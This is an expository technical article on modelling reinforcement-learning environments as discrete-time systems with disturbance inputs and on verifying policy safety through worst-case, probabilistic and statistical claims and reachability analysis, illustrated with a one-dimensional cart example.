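# Discrete-time stochastic dynamical systems with disturbance inputs as models for verifying the safety of reinforcement-learning policies

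## States, actions, disturbances and the closed loop

A discrete-time dynamical system is a mathematical model of something that changes in steps, with a rule that gives its next condition from its current one. Control engineers use such models to design regulators and autopilots. Researchers also use them to prove things about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. This training produces a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that turns the current situation into an action. People can't determine from the network's weights alone whether the policy is safe, because the same action can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. Proving that a policy keeps a walking robot upright requires a model of the robot, the floor, and anything that might push the robot off balance.

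### The equation and its parts

At step t the system has a state x_t, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. Two inputs act on it. The policy supplies the action u_t, for instance the torque at a joint. The disturbance w_t is everything else that pushes on the system during that step. A transition function f combines the three:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

States belong to a set X, actions to a set U and disturbances to a set W. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) defines the model this way, with φ in place of f. The function is deterministic, so the same state, action and disturbance always give the same next state, and all uncertainty about the future comes from w_t and the starting state. This form has the full expressive power of the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning. The researchers also wanted it for a practical reason, because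 an explicit list of disturbances records a failure in a form that anyone can replay.

The term "disturbance" covers quite different things. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) includes modeling errors, outside pushes, sensor noise and actuator faults. In the driving scenarios of Stanford's *black box safety validation*, disturbances also include the weather and the behavior of other agents. Unlike the others, modeling errors are differences between f and the real machine rather than events in the world, but they are treated as if something had pushed the machine by that amount.

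Whether an input is an action or a disturbance depends on how the safety statement treats it. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) shows this with a system that has only one input. The input is an action if safety requires only that *some* sequence of inputs keeps the system out of unsafe states, and the task is then to find such a sequence. If *every* sequence must keep the system out of unsafe states, the input is a disturbance.

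A one-dimensional example is enough to show most of what follows, and later calculations return to it. Picture a cart on a track, with x_t its distance in meters from the middle. The transition function adds everything up:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$$

The policy is π(x) = −0.5x, which moves the cart halfway back to the middle at each step. The track ends two meters from the middle on either side, so the unsafe set X_u, the states the system must never enter, is all x with |x| > 2.

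Once the policy is fixed, u_t is no longer a free quantity, and putting π(x_t) in its place gives the closed loop, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t), w_t). For the cart this is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$$

Let the cart start at x_0 = 1 and let the first four disturbances be 0.3, −0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Then

- x_1 = 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 = 0.8
- x_2 = 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.2
- x_3 = 0.5 · (−0.2) + 0.9 = 0.8
- x_4 = 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9

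The starting state and the list of disturbances together form a scenario, and the resulting sequence 1, 0.8, −0.2, 0.8, 0.9 is its trajectory. Each scenario has exactly one trajectory. This one stays well inside the track, but if the last disturbance is 1.7 instead of 0.5, x_4 becomes 2.1, which is off the end. The policy and the starting state are the same in both runs, so a safety statement about a policy means little unless we specify which disturbances it covers.

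A safety statement must also specify where runs begin and how long they last. An initial set X_0 contains the permitted starting states; for the cart, this could be the interval from −1 to 1. An initial distribution also assigns probabilities to the starting states, for example by making them all equally likely. The horizon H is the number of steps the statement covers. Some statements have no time limit, but these cannot hold under some kinds of disturbance. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that if the random disturbance has no upper bound, the state will leave the safe set at some finite time with probability 1, whatever the controller does.

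Staying out of the unsafe set X_u is often not enough, since a robot that never moves may do that. The reach-avoid property also requires the system to reach a target set, without entering the unsafe set first. Definitions differ on whether the system must stay safe after it reaches the target. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) requires safety only until arrival, while *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires it at every step up to the horizon. Suppose the cart's target set is every position within half a meter of the middle. The run that ends at 2.1 passed through −0.2 on the way, so it satisfies the first definition but violates the second.

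### The same parts in a walking robot

A more practical example is the two-legged robot in Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard simulated task for training and comparing policies. The robot moves in a vertical plane and has seven body parts joined by six hinges. Its state consists of nine positions and nine velocities. By default the policy receives 17 of these 18 numbers, because the task leaves out how far the robot has walked. An action consists of six torques, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

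Here a physics simulator computes f in place of an explicit formula. Each evaluation runs the simulator for four increments of 0.002 seconds, so one step lasts 0.008 seconds and the default horizon of 1,000 steps is eight seconds of walking. Gymnasium classifies the robot as unhealthy when its torso is lower than 0.8 or higher than 2.0 meters, or tilts more than one radian (about 57 degrees) either way, and these states are a natural choice for X_u.

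Every run begins from the same upright posture, with a random offset of at most 0.005 on each position and velocity, so the initial set X_0 is tiny. A proof that holds for all of X_0 covers a robot that starts nearly at rest and close to that posture, but not one that starts mid-stride or after a stumble.

The standard task has no disturbance w, and its only randomness is in the initial state. Curcio and colleagues add disturbances for their robustness tests in *SMC-ES*. At each step they multiply the sensor readings by 1 + w and add w to the motor commands (scaled to the range of the motor and clipped at its limits), with w drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01. If each reading and each command gets its own draw, that makes 17 + 6 = 23 random numbers per step. A single scenario for eight seconds of walking then consists of about 23,000 numbers, compared with five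 for the cart's four steps.

With sensor noise, the policy computes its action from a corrupted reading, so the action is no longer π(x_t) for the true state x_t. The usual solution is to include the reading in the state. The policy then depends only on the reading, w_t determines the next reading, and the closed loop has the same form as before.

### What training optimizes

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return,

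$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation is an average over starting states and disturbances. In the walking task the robot earns a point for every step it stays healthy, plus its forward speed, minus a small charge for large torques. Suppose a policy earns 5,000 in every run that goes well, but in one run out of fifty it falls at once and earns nothing. Its average is 4,900. On a chart of scores it looks excellent, and it falls over in 2% of runs.

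Safe reinforcement learning gives unwanted events a cost and usually requires the average total cost of a run, or episode, to stay within a budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a constraint gives no guarantee for individual trajectories. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25. They found the same problem in trained policies. On one navigation task, policies trained with a well-known constrained method had a mean cost of 19, under the budget, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

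Policies with similar returns can also have different risks. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo trained four reinforcement-learning baselines to fly a simulated quadrotor, and all four converged to comparable returns. When the researchers then sampled scenarios from the same region of starting states for all four, the share with a safety violation ranged from about 5% to about 48% across the baselines.

One might hope that the trouble goes away when the reward measures safety itself. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a hinged pole upright, the return does cover the safety constraint completely. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, trained decision-tree policies on it and then tried to prove them safe for 200 steps from every permitted start. No policy with near-maximal return passed, and for one of them the proof got only as far as 27 steps. (This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Their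 verifier overestimates the set of states the cart can reach, so a failed proof doesn't establish that the pole ever falls.)

### Three kinds of safety claim

The strictest claim about a closed loop is that no allowed scenario reaches the unsafe set:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \ \forall w_0,\dots,w_{H-1} \in W,\ \ \forall t \le H:\quad x_t \notin X_u$$

This worst-case claim contains no probabilities, so a single bad scenario refutes it, however unlikely. It does not cover disturbances outside W. Akinwande and colleagues prove claims of this type for neural-network controllers, with W as a set of admissible perturbations.

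The probabilistic claim tolerates some failures and limits how often they happen:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0:\quad \Pr\big(x_t \in X_u \text{ for some } t \le H\big) \le \varepsilon$$

A requirement that the system stay safe with probability at least p makes sense only if the disturbance w has a probability distribution, and proving it usually requires knowing that distribution. Chatterjee and colleagues state their safety property this way, with p = 1 − ε and no time limit.

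Often the distribution is unknown, or the system is too complicated for a calculation, and the verifier has only a finite number of samples. Because samples can mislead, the statistical claim is that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of reaching X_u is at most ε. Here ε bounds how often the policy's future runs fail, and δ bounds how often a check of this kind would approve a policy that should be rejected. If a policy fails in exactly 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent runs is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so a clean record of 100 runs is poor evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

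Curcio and colleagues begin *SMC-ES* with the worst-case problem of finding a policy that violates no constraint in any scenario. They note that for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty, even deciding whether such a policy exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They use the statistical claim instead, with ε and δ both set to 1% in their experiments.

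Under the theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the *expected* cost stays within budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This bound applies only to the average, so however high the confidence level, a single run can still go as badly as those in Tetteh and Fleming's illustration.

### Every start, or the average start

The probabilistic claim above bounds the probability of failure separately for each initial state. A similarly worded but weaker claim bounds the probability of failure when the initial state and the disturbances are both drawn at random.

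The cart shows how far apart the two can be. Take a single step and suppose, for this calculation only, that w_0 is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.6 and 1.6. From x_0 = 1 the cart lands at 0.5 + w_0, which is beyond 2 when w_0 exceeds 1.5. That is a stretch of 0.1 out of 3.2, so the cart fails with probability 3.1%. From the middle of the track it can't fail in one step at all. Failure is possible only for |x_0| > 0.8, where its probability is (0.5|x_0| − 0.4)/3.2. With all starts between −1 and 1 equally likely, the average is

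$$\int_{0.8}^{1} \frac{0.5\,x - 0.4}{3.2}\,dx = \frac{0.01}{3.2} \approx 0.31\%$$

With ε = 1%, a run from a random start fails with probability at most ε, but this bound does not hold from every start, because the failure probability reaches 3% at the two ends of X_0. All the failures come from those ends, and the average over X_0 is ten times lower. The average can understate the worst case by any factor. If a policy always fails from a corner that makes up a thousandth of X_0 and never fails elsewhere, its average failure probability is 0.1%.

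(There is a still stronger reading, in which one draw of w_0 has to be safe for all starts at once. Now both w_0 > 1.5 and w_0 < −1.5 count as failures, and the probability doubles to 6.25%. Since a real run has only one start, this is rarely the quantity of interest.)

Published guarantees use both orders. In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) define a controller's safety as the lowest probability of staying safe from any starting state in X_0. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) guarantee with confidence 1 − δ over the samples that, for every starting state in a certified set, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. *SMC-ES* also gives an ε and a δ, but it treats the starting state as part of the random scenario, so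 its guarantee is an average over starting states and can differ in strength from one that holds for every state, even when the ε and δ are the same.

Which figure a user needs depends on how runs begin in practice. If starts vary from run to run as the initial distribution assumes, the averaged figure is the failure rate the user will see. If a machine always starts from the same spot on a factory floor, and that spot is in the corner where failures are more likely, the average will understate its failure rate.

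A guarantee "for every initial state" covers only the states in X_0, so it is stronger when X_0 is larger. König and colleagues also worked on a task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley within 200 steps. They divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and checked each one, and in 53 of 60 runs they obtained a policy that provably succeeds from all of them. They report that related proofs for the same task cover only 15 to 30% of those starting positions. Ordinary training may leave some failures uncorrected because it encounters rare failing starts only by chance, so in further training they begin about half of the episodes in the regions where the proof failed.

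### Four views of the disturbance

Verifiers differ most in how they model the disturbance w_t. Akinwande and colleagues assume an adversary picks the most damaging value from a known set. Chatterjee and colleagues treat w_t as a random variable with a known distribution, and Mazouz and colleagues use a normal distribution of known spread. In *SMC-ES*, a simulator draws w_t at random, so the verifier can sample as many scenarios as the computing budget allows without needing a formula for their probabilities. Wu and colleagues know f and the set W but not how likely each value in W is, which they must infer from a finite collection of observed disturbances. These approaches share the same equation but support different claims and require different mathematics. For the cart, with x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t, whether |x| stays at or below 2 depends on what w_t can be.

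## Writing randomness as an input or as a transition probability

Papers on reinforcement learning often have no w_t in them at all. They describe the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix only the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities make up the transition kernel P. For a state x, an action u and a set A of possible next states,

$$P(A \mid x, u) = \Pr(x_{t+1} \in A \mid x_t = x,\ u_t = u)$$

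For each x and u, the kernel is a probability distribution over next states. It must also be measurable in x and u. This condition is mild, but without it, averages over the kernel might not exist. "Markov" means that once we know x_t and u_t, nothing earlier in the run changes these probabilities.

Much verification work uses a deterministic f and a random w instead. The two descriptions are interchangeable for computing probabilities, and the proof is short. But the choice matters if a verifier also wants to replay a failure or bound a disturbance.

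### The proof in both directions

Start with f and a distribution p for the disturbance. This distribution may depend on the current state and action, as it does in the general model of Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*. Given those two, however, w_t must be independent of everything that happened before. The kernel is then the probability that f sends w_t into A:

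$$P(A \mid x, u) = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x,u,w) \in A\}\; p(dw \mid x, u)$$

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The lecture notes *Dynamic Programming* go through this step and show where the independence comes in. If earlier disturbances carried extra information about w_t, they would carry information about x_{t+1} too, and the process would not be Markov in x.

Now suppose the cart's disturbance is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 meters. Then P(· | x, u) is a normal distribution centered at x + u, which is 0.5x under the policy π(x) = −0.5x. From x = 1, the cart runs off the right end if w > 1.5, which is three standard deviations above the mean and has probability 0.13%.

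We can also start from a kernel P and construct f. One simple way is to let the disturbance be the next state, so that f(x, u, w) = w, and draw w from P(· | x, u). This representation is artificial, as *Dynamic Programming* notes, because f no longer contains any dynamics. A more useful construction draws w uniformly from [0, 1] at every step, whatever the state and action.

Two outcomes are enough to show the idea. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, a paper first presented in 2000, take a state and action that lead to one next state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. Their f returns the first if w ≤ 1/3 and the second otherwise. To make a full chain, let state 1 lead to itself with probability 1/3 and to state 2 with probability 2/3, and let state 2 lead to either state with probability 1/2:

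- f(1, w) = 1 if w ≤ 1/3, and 2 otherwise
- f(2, w) = 1 if w ≤ 1/2, and 2 otherwise

From state 1, the disturbances 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 give the trajectory 1, 2, 1, 1. With more outcomes, we divide [0, 1] into more intervals, each with length equal to the probability of its outcome.

If the next state is a real number, the cumulative distribution function F(y | x, u) = P((−∞, y] | x, u) takes over the job of the intervals. Define

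$$f(x,u,w) = \inf\{\,y : F(y \mid x,u) \ge w\,\}$$

This is the inverse distribution function, also called the quantile function. Because F never decreases and is continuous from the right, f(x, u, w) ≤ y holds exactly when w ≤ F(y | x, u). Since w is uniform, this happens with probability F(y | x, u), so the next state has the required distribution. For the cart, f(x, u, w) = x + u + 0.5 Φ⁻¹(w), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. From x = 1, the cart runs off the right end when w is above 0.99865.

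The general result applies to states with several coordinates because it covers every Borel space, a class that Bertsekas and Shreve describe as containing any reasonable subset of n-dimensional space. A theorem of Kuratowski lets us label the points of such a space with real numbers (roughly, by interleaving the digits of the coordinates). We use the quantile function for the labels' distribution to generate a label, then convert it back to a point in the space. *The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) gives this proof, and *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018) credits the result to Kallenberg as the Randomisation Lemma. The labeling is usually too discontinuous to be practical for computation, and simulators instead use several random numbers per step.

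If w is drawn independently at each step, whole trajectories also have the same probabilities in both forms, so the expected return and the probability of failure are the same.

### Correlated disturbances, randomized policies and partial observation

Wind breaks the independence that the proof needs, because a gust at one step usually means a gust at the next. Suppose the cart's disturbance follows w_t = 0.8 w_{t−1} + e_t, where e_t is fresh normal noise with standard deviation 0.3. Each w_t on its own still has standard deviation 0.5. But the cart's position no longer determines the probabilities of its next position, so it isn't a proper state. The remedy is to add the memory of the noise to the state. With m_t = w_{t−1},

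$$m_{t+1} = 0.8\,m_t + e_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.8\,m_t + e_t$$

The state is now the pair (x_t, m_t), and the disturbance is e_t, which is again independent. *Dynamic Programming* treats time lags in the same way, by adding x_{t−1} and u_{t−1} to the state if the next state also depends on them.

Ignoring the correlation can make large deviations seem more than forty times rarer than they are. If the track had no ends, the cart at some late step would be more than two meters from the middle 0.05% of the time with independent disturbances and 2.3% of the time with correlated ones. A histogram of the individual disturbances would look the same in both cases. The larger state also requires a larger initial set, because a claim about every start must now specify which gusts may already be blowing at step 0.

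Many learned policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Such a policy is itself a kernel from states to actions, so the same proof gives a function π(x, v) with v uniform. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) writes policies this way, as functions of their own noise and the history. If v is treated as part of w, the closed loop is again deterministic given the state and the disturbance. This is harmless when w is random, but an adversary who chooses w also chooses v, so the verifier checks the worst action the policy could ever take. To avoid this, v has to stay random while the adversary chooses the rest of w. Safety work can't always avoid randomized policies because problems with a cost budget sometimes require them, as *Dynamic Programming* points out.

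If a policy with noisy sensors reacts only to its latest reading, h(x_t, w_t), the closed loop is

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi(h(x_t, w_t)),\ w_t\big)$$

which is still a function of x_t and w_t, so the reading itself need not be in the state. A policy with memory is different. Suppose the cart's controller smooths its readings y_t by computing m_{t+1} = 0.5 m_t + 0.5 y_t, and then applies u_t = −0.5 m_{t+1}. From x = 1, with no noise anywhere, the cart moves to 0.75 if m_t = 0 but to 0.5 if m_t = 1. The state of the closed loop must therefore include m_t. The same goes for the internal memory of a recurrent neural network, which can have hundreds of components. A policy that used every past reading would need a state that grows at each step.

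### Why many verifiers write the disturbance out

Curcio and colleagues also use replayable failures in training. When a check finds failing scenarios, they add them to the set in which the next policy must stay safe. The kernel alone doesn't allow this, because a recorded trajectory shows only where the old policy's actions led, not where a new policy's different actions would have led.

Ng and Jordan searched for good policies by drawing a fixed batch of scenarios once and judging every candidate on it, which makes the estimated return an ordinary deterministic function of the policy's parameters. With 30 scenarios, they trained policies to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away. In 500 test rides the longest route was about 1.07 km, whereas earlier work on the same simulator had reported about 7 km. Fixed scenarios don't account for all of this improvement, since the researchers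 also picked the policy's input features by hand. Most simulators already support fixed scenarios, because the random numbers they use can be supplied from outside. A physical machine doesn't, because nobody can exactly reproduce a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

An explicit f also lets us compare neighboring states under the same disturbance. If the same w acts on the cart at positions x and y, the next positions are 0.5|x − y| apart. The closed loop therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, which bounds how much the next position changes per unit change in the current one. A verifier who has checked one start against a sequence of disturbances can use this constant to bound the positions reached from nearby starts under the same sequence. Because f is defined without probabilities, we can also drop the distribution of w and let an adversary choose w.

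### Why others keep the kernel

With enough records of states, actions and next states, we can estimate the transition kernel P as closely as we like, but we cannot identify the function f from such data, however much we collect.

Kernels also suit any quantity that is an average. A value function, which gives the expected return from each state, depends on the environment's dynamics only through the kernel P. So do the supermartingale certificates that *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) obtains from value functions. Their conditions limit the expected next value of a function of the state, and this expectation is the same for every f with the same kernel.

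Systems that switch between modes are another natural use. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, define a discrete-time stochastic hybrid system as a tuple (Q, n, U, Σ, T_x, T_q, R):

- Q is the set of modes, and n(q) is the number of continuous variables in mode q. The full state is a pair (q, x).
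- U and Σ contain the two parts of the action. The part u in U affects mode switches and motion within a mode, and the part σ in Σ affects only the reset after a switch.
- T_q gives the probabilities of the next mode.
- T_x gives the distribution of the continuous variables if the mode stays the same.
- R gives their distribution if the mode changes.

At each step the system draws a new mode q′ from T_q, and then draws the continuous variables from T_x or R. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a single kernel on the full state:

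$$P\big(\{q'\}\times A \mid (q,x),(u,\sigma)\big) = T_q(q' \mid (q,x),u)\cdot\begin{cases} T_x(A \mid (q,x),u) & q'=q\\ R(A \mid (q,x),\sigma,q') & q'\neq q\end{cases}$$

The hybrid system is an ordinary controlled Markov process, so methods for computing safety probabilities from a transition kernel apply to it. We can force a switch when x leaves some region by setting the probability of staying in the current mode to zero outside that region.

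*Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with a thermostat meant to keep a room between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. Each minute, a command to switch the heater takes effect with probability 0.8. The temperature follows x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.1(x_t − 10.5) + noise, plus 10 if the heater is on, and the noise has standard deviation 1. If the room reaches 80 with the heater on, the next temperature is about 83 on average, because switching takes a full step. The heater has a 20% chance of still being on after that, in which case the temperature rises to about 86.

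We could also write the thermostat with inputs, using a uniform random number v and having the heater follow its command when v ≤ 0.8. The researchers derived T_x from an equation with additive noise. But mode switches can make f discontinuous even when the kernel is smooth. Suppose the probability that a heater is on at the next step falls smoothly as the room gets warmer. For any fixed w, the next mode is either on or off, so as x varies the mode either jumps somewhere or stays constant. If it stayed constant for every w, the probability would be constant too, but it falls as the room warms. Every f for this kernel therefore has jumps, and a verifier that needs a Lipschitz constant for f can't handle it directly.

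Jost, Kell and Rodrigues (2012), in *Representation of Markov chains by random maps*, study when this problem arises. A measurable f exists under very weak conditions, but a continuous f requires stronger ones. According to *On the regular representation of measures* (2016), their methods turn smooth kernels into smooth maps if the possible next states form a convex set and the probability density is positive on it. The cart's normal distribution meets both conditions, but a set containing only "on" and "off" is not convex.

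### One kernel, many transition functions

Suppose the cart is at x = 1, takes the action u = −0.5, and ends up at 2.1, off the track. With f(x, u, w) = x + u + w, the disturbance must have been w = 1.6. With the same disturbance, the stronger action u = −1.5 would have led to 1 − 1.5 + 1.6 = 1.1, which is safe.

A different transition function, g, equals x + u + w when x + u ≥ 0 and x + u − w when x + u < 0, so a positive w always pushes the cart away from the middle. Because the normal distribution is symmetric around 0, g has the same kernel as f. But under g, with the same disturbance of 1.6, the stronger action would have led to −0.5 − 1.6 = −2.1, off the other end. No record of the cart's positions and actions, however long, is enough to choose between f and g, though someone who knows what pushed the cart may be able to.

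Oberst and Sontag ran into this problem when asking whether a different treatment would have saved a patient. In their numerical example, four possible next states have these probabilities:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under action a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Under action a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Action a led to state 2. If we build f by laying the intervals out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then w was between 0.25 and 0.5, and a′ would have led to state 3. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same values of w would have led to state 4. An outcome of 3 seems odd, because a′ makes state 3 less likely than a does and state 2 equally likely. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases by assuming *counterfactual stability*, meaning that the outcome changes from i to j only if the new action makes j more likely relative to i. Their f satisfies this by adding an independent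 random number (from a Gumbel distribution) to the logarithm of each state's probability and choosing the state with the largest total. They acknowledge that data can't test such assumptions.

Without an assumption of this kind, the probability that a′ would have led to state 4 could be anything from 0 to 1. The table is compatible with one f in which every w that produced state 2 under a produces state 4 under a′, and with another in which none does. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that bounds covering all compatible models are often this wide, and that loose bounds compound over several steps. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives more informative bounds, even when P itself is uncertain, by assuming counterfactual stability and a related monotonicity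 condition.

The probability of failure is the same under f and g, so the choice between them doesn't affect a statistical check on freshly drawn scenarios. It does matter when scenarios are reused. Ng and Jordan prove this with an extreme case in which every action leads to a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy is worth 0. They construct f so that each action has its own set of bad values of w. Each set consists of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and total length one half, and every set of this kind belongs to some action. However many scenarios we draw, there is an action whose bad set misses all of them, and the policy that always takes this action gets a perfect score on the sample. If w ≤ 0.5 were bad for every action instead, the kernel would be the same, but there would not always be such a policy.

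They also tried a milder version in a small grid world, where they scrambled w differently for each state and action without changing the kernel. The policies they found were slightly worse. They also prove that if the closed-loop functions are Lipschitz and their family is not too rich, a moderate number of scenarios gives accurate estimates for all policies at once. In general, though, a policy that survives the recorded failures it trained on still needs to be tested on new scenarios, as Curcio and colleagues do to verify theirs.

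### When is a disturbance bounded?

Worst-case verification needs a bound on the set of next states that f can reach as w ranges over W. It usually starts by assuming that the set W of disturbances is bounded, but that assumption doesn't provide such a bound by itself. For example, the cart's normal disturbance is unbounded, yet the quantile construction produces the same cart with w between 0 and 1. An adversary who can choose any w in that interval can still move the cart arbitrarily far by choosing w close enough to 1.

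Trimming W does not reliably fix this, because its effect depends on how w is mapped to the push. Suppose we keep only the values from 0.005 to 0.995, which have total probability 99%. In the quantile construction, this limits the push on the cart to 1.29 meters either way. Now suppose we shift w by a half before applying the quantile function, subtracting 1 if the result exceeds 1. The shifted number is still uniform, so the kernel doesn't change. But the same trimming now removes the smallest pushes and leaves the adversary all the largest, so the push has no limit. A bound on w therefore has to come from knowledge of what physically pushes the machine, in units such as meters or newtons.

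## Worst-case verification against a bounded disturbance

Worst-case verification takes the set W of possible disturbances as given, and a policy passes if the closed loop stays safe for every sequence of values from W. This requires knowing which disturbances are possible, but not how likely they are. Someone who knows the cart's surroundings may be confident that nothing will push it more than half a meter in one step, but it is much harder to know how often each strength of push occurs, or whether one strong push makes another more likely.

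In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) argued for this approach when most control theory treated disturbances as random. Their model assumes only that the disturbances, sensor errors and starting state each lie in a given bounded set. They expected this to help where such sets are easier to describe than probability distributions, and where a system must meet its tolerances with certainty. Their examples include chemical processes that must avoid a critical region and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

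A worst-case proof holds however the disturbances are correlated, because it covers every sequence of disturbances in W. Correlated gusts made large deviations of the cart far more common than independent gusts did, but the same proof covers both cases as long as each gust lies in W. It also covers disturbances that react to the system, such as a driver who brakes whenever the car behind comes close.

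### Working backward from the safe set

Bertsekas and Rhodes treat the problem as a game between the controller and nature. Nature picks the starting state, the controller picks an action, nature picks a disturbance, and so on, with both sides knowing all earlier moves. They solve the game from the last step backward. Suppose the state must end up in a set T. We first shrink T to the set E of points that stay in T whatever disturbance nature adds. We then collect all states from which some action leads into E. These are exactly the states from which the controller can guarantee ending in T one step later. Repeating the two operations gives the states from which it can guarantee this in two steps, then three, and so on. If the system must also stay safe on the way, we discard the unsafe states after each round.

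If the cart follows the policy π(x) = −0.5x and pushes can move it up to 1.2 meters, no starting position guarantees three safe steps. The track ends 2 meters from the middle, so the cart must be within 0.8 meters of the middle just before the last push to be sure of staying on. The policy halves the cart's distance from the middle before each push, so the cart must start the last step within 1.6 meters. The same calculation shows that it must start the second step within 0.8 meters. This can't be guaranteed after the first step, because a push of 1.2 meters can leave the cart more than 0.8 meters from the middle wherever it starts. Even from the middle, three pushes of 1.2 meters in the same direction take the cart to 1.2, 1.8 and then 2.1 meters.

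A single operator on sets captures one round of this calculation. For any set of states Z, let

$$R(Z) = \{x \in Z:\ \text{some } u \in U \text{ gives } f(x,u,w) \in Z \text{ for every } w \in W\}$$

The safe set S contains all states outside X_u. R(S) contains the states from which the controller can guarantee one more safe step, and applying R n times gives Rⁿ(S), the states from which it can guarantee n. If R(S) = S, the controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from any state in S, because each of these states has an action that keeps the next state in S under every allowed disturbance. With a fixed policy there is no choice of u, and R(S) = S means that S is a robust invariant set, which the closed loop cannot leave under any allowed disturbance.

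If R(S) is smaller than S, there may still be a nonempty set Z inside S with R(Z) = Z. The controller can keep the system safe forever from at least one state exactly when such a set exists. It needs no memory or clock, because an action that keeps the system in Z from state x works every time the system returns to x.

The operator can distinguish a bad policy from an impossible task. If the cart's controller can choose any u between −1 and 1, again with pushes of up to 1.2 meters, the first five sets Rⁿ(S) extend 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 meters from the middle, and the sixth is empty. The best possible controller can therefore guarantee five steps, compared with two for π. Guaranteeing more steps would require a stronger motor or a longer track.

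Applying R repeatedly and keeping the states that remain after every round can give a larger set than the states that are safe forever. For example, a vehicle loads fuel at a depot, burns one unit per step, and becomes unsafe when the tank is empty. If the tank has no maximum size, the vehicle can guarantee any number of safe steps fixed in advance by loading more units of fuel than that number. The depot therefore belongs to Rⁿ(S) for every n. But every load eventually runs out, so the depot does not belong to the set of states that are safe forever.

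Limiting the tank's size removes the discrepancy, as compactness does in general. A set of ordinary vectors is compact if it is closed and bounded. The limit is correct if, from some n onward, the state-action pairs that allow n more safe steps form a compact set. This holds if there are finitely many states and actions, as in any digital computer. It also holds if f is continuous, w is added to it, and the safe set and the action set are both compact.

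The limit can be wrong only because the choice of action can depend on n. When the policy is fixed, no disturbance sequence can cause a failure at any step from a state that remains after every round, so the limit is always correct.

### Following a fixed policy forward

For a fixed policy, we can also start from X_0 and compute everything the closed loop might do. The reachable sets are

$$X_{t+1} = \{f(x,\pi(x),w):\ x \in X_t,\ w \in W\}$$

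and the policy is safe up to the horizon if none of them touches X_u.

Suppose the cart starts anywhere between −1 and 1, with |w| ≤ 0.5. After one step it is at most 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 = 1 from the middle, so X_1 is again the interval [−1, 1], and so is every later set. This interval is robustly invariant, and the cart always stays at least a meter from either end of the track. More generally, if the cart is within r of the middle and each push is at most d, its next position is within 0.5r + d of the middle. The whole safe set [−2, 2] is therefore invariant exactly when 0.5 · 2 + d ≤ 2, that is, when d ≤ 1. If d is larger, a push can send a cart at the end of the track off it in one step.

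Reachable sets of a neural-network policy rarely have such a simple shape, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set (often a box) that certainly contains the true one. If the larger set does not intersect X_u, the true one doesn't either, but if it does intersect X_u, the result is inconclusive.

Each over-approximation is the starting point for the next, so excess from one step enters all later ones. Stable dynamics shrink the excess, but if it grows by 10% per step, it is more than a hundred times larger after 50 steps. Ignoring how variables depend on each other also adds excess. When x is between −1 and 1, the policy's action u is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier keeps only these two ranges, it has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, which never happens. The bound on the cart's distance from the middle then grows to 2 meters after one step and 3.5 after two,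 so the proof fails even though the cart never leaves [−1, 1].

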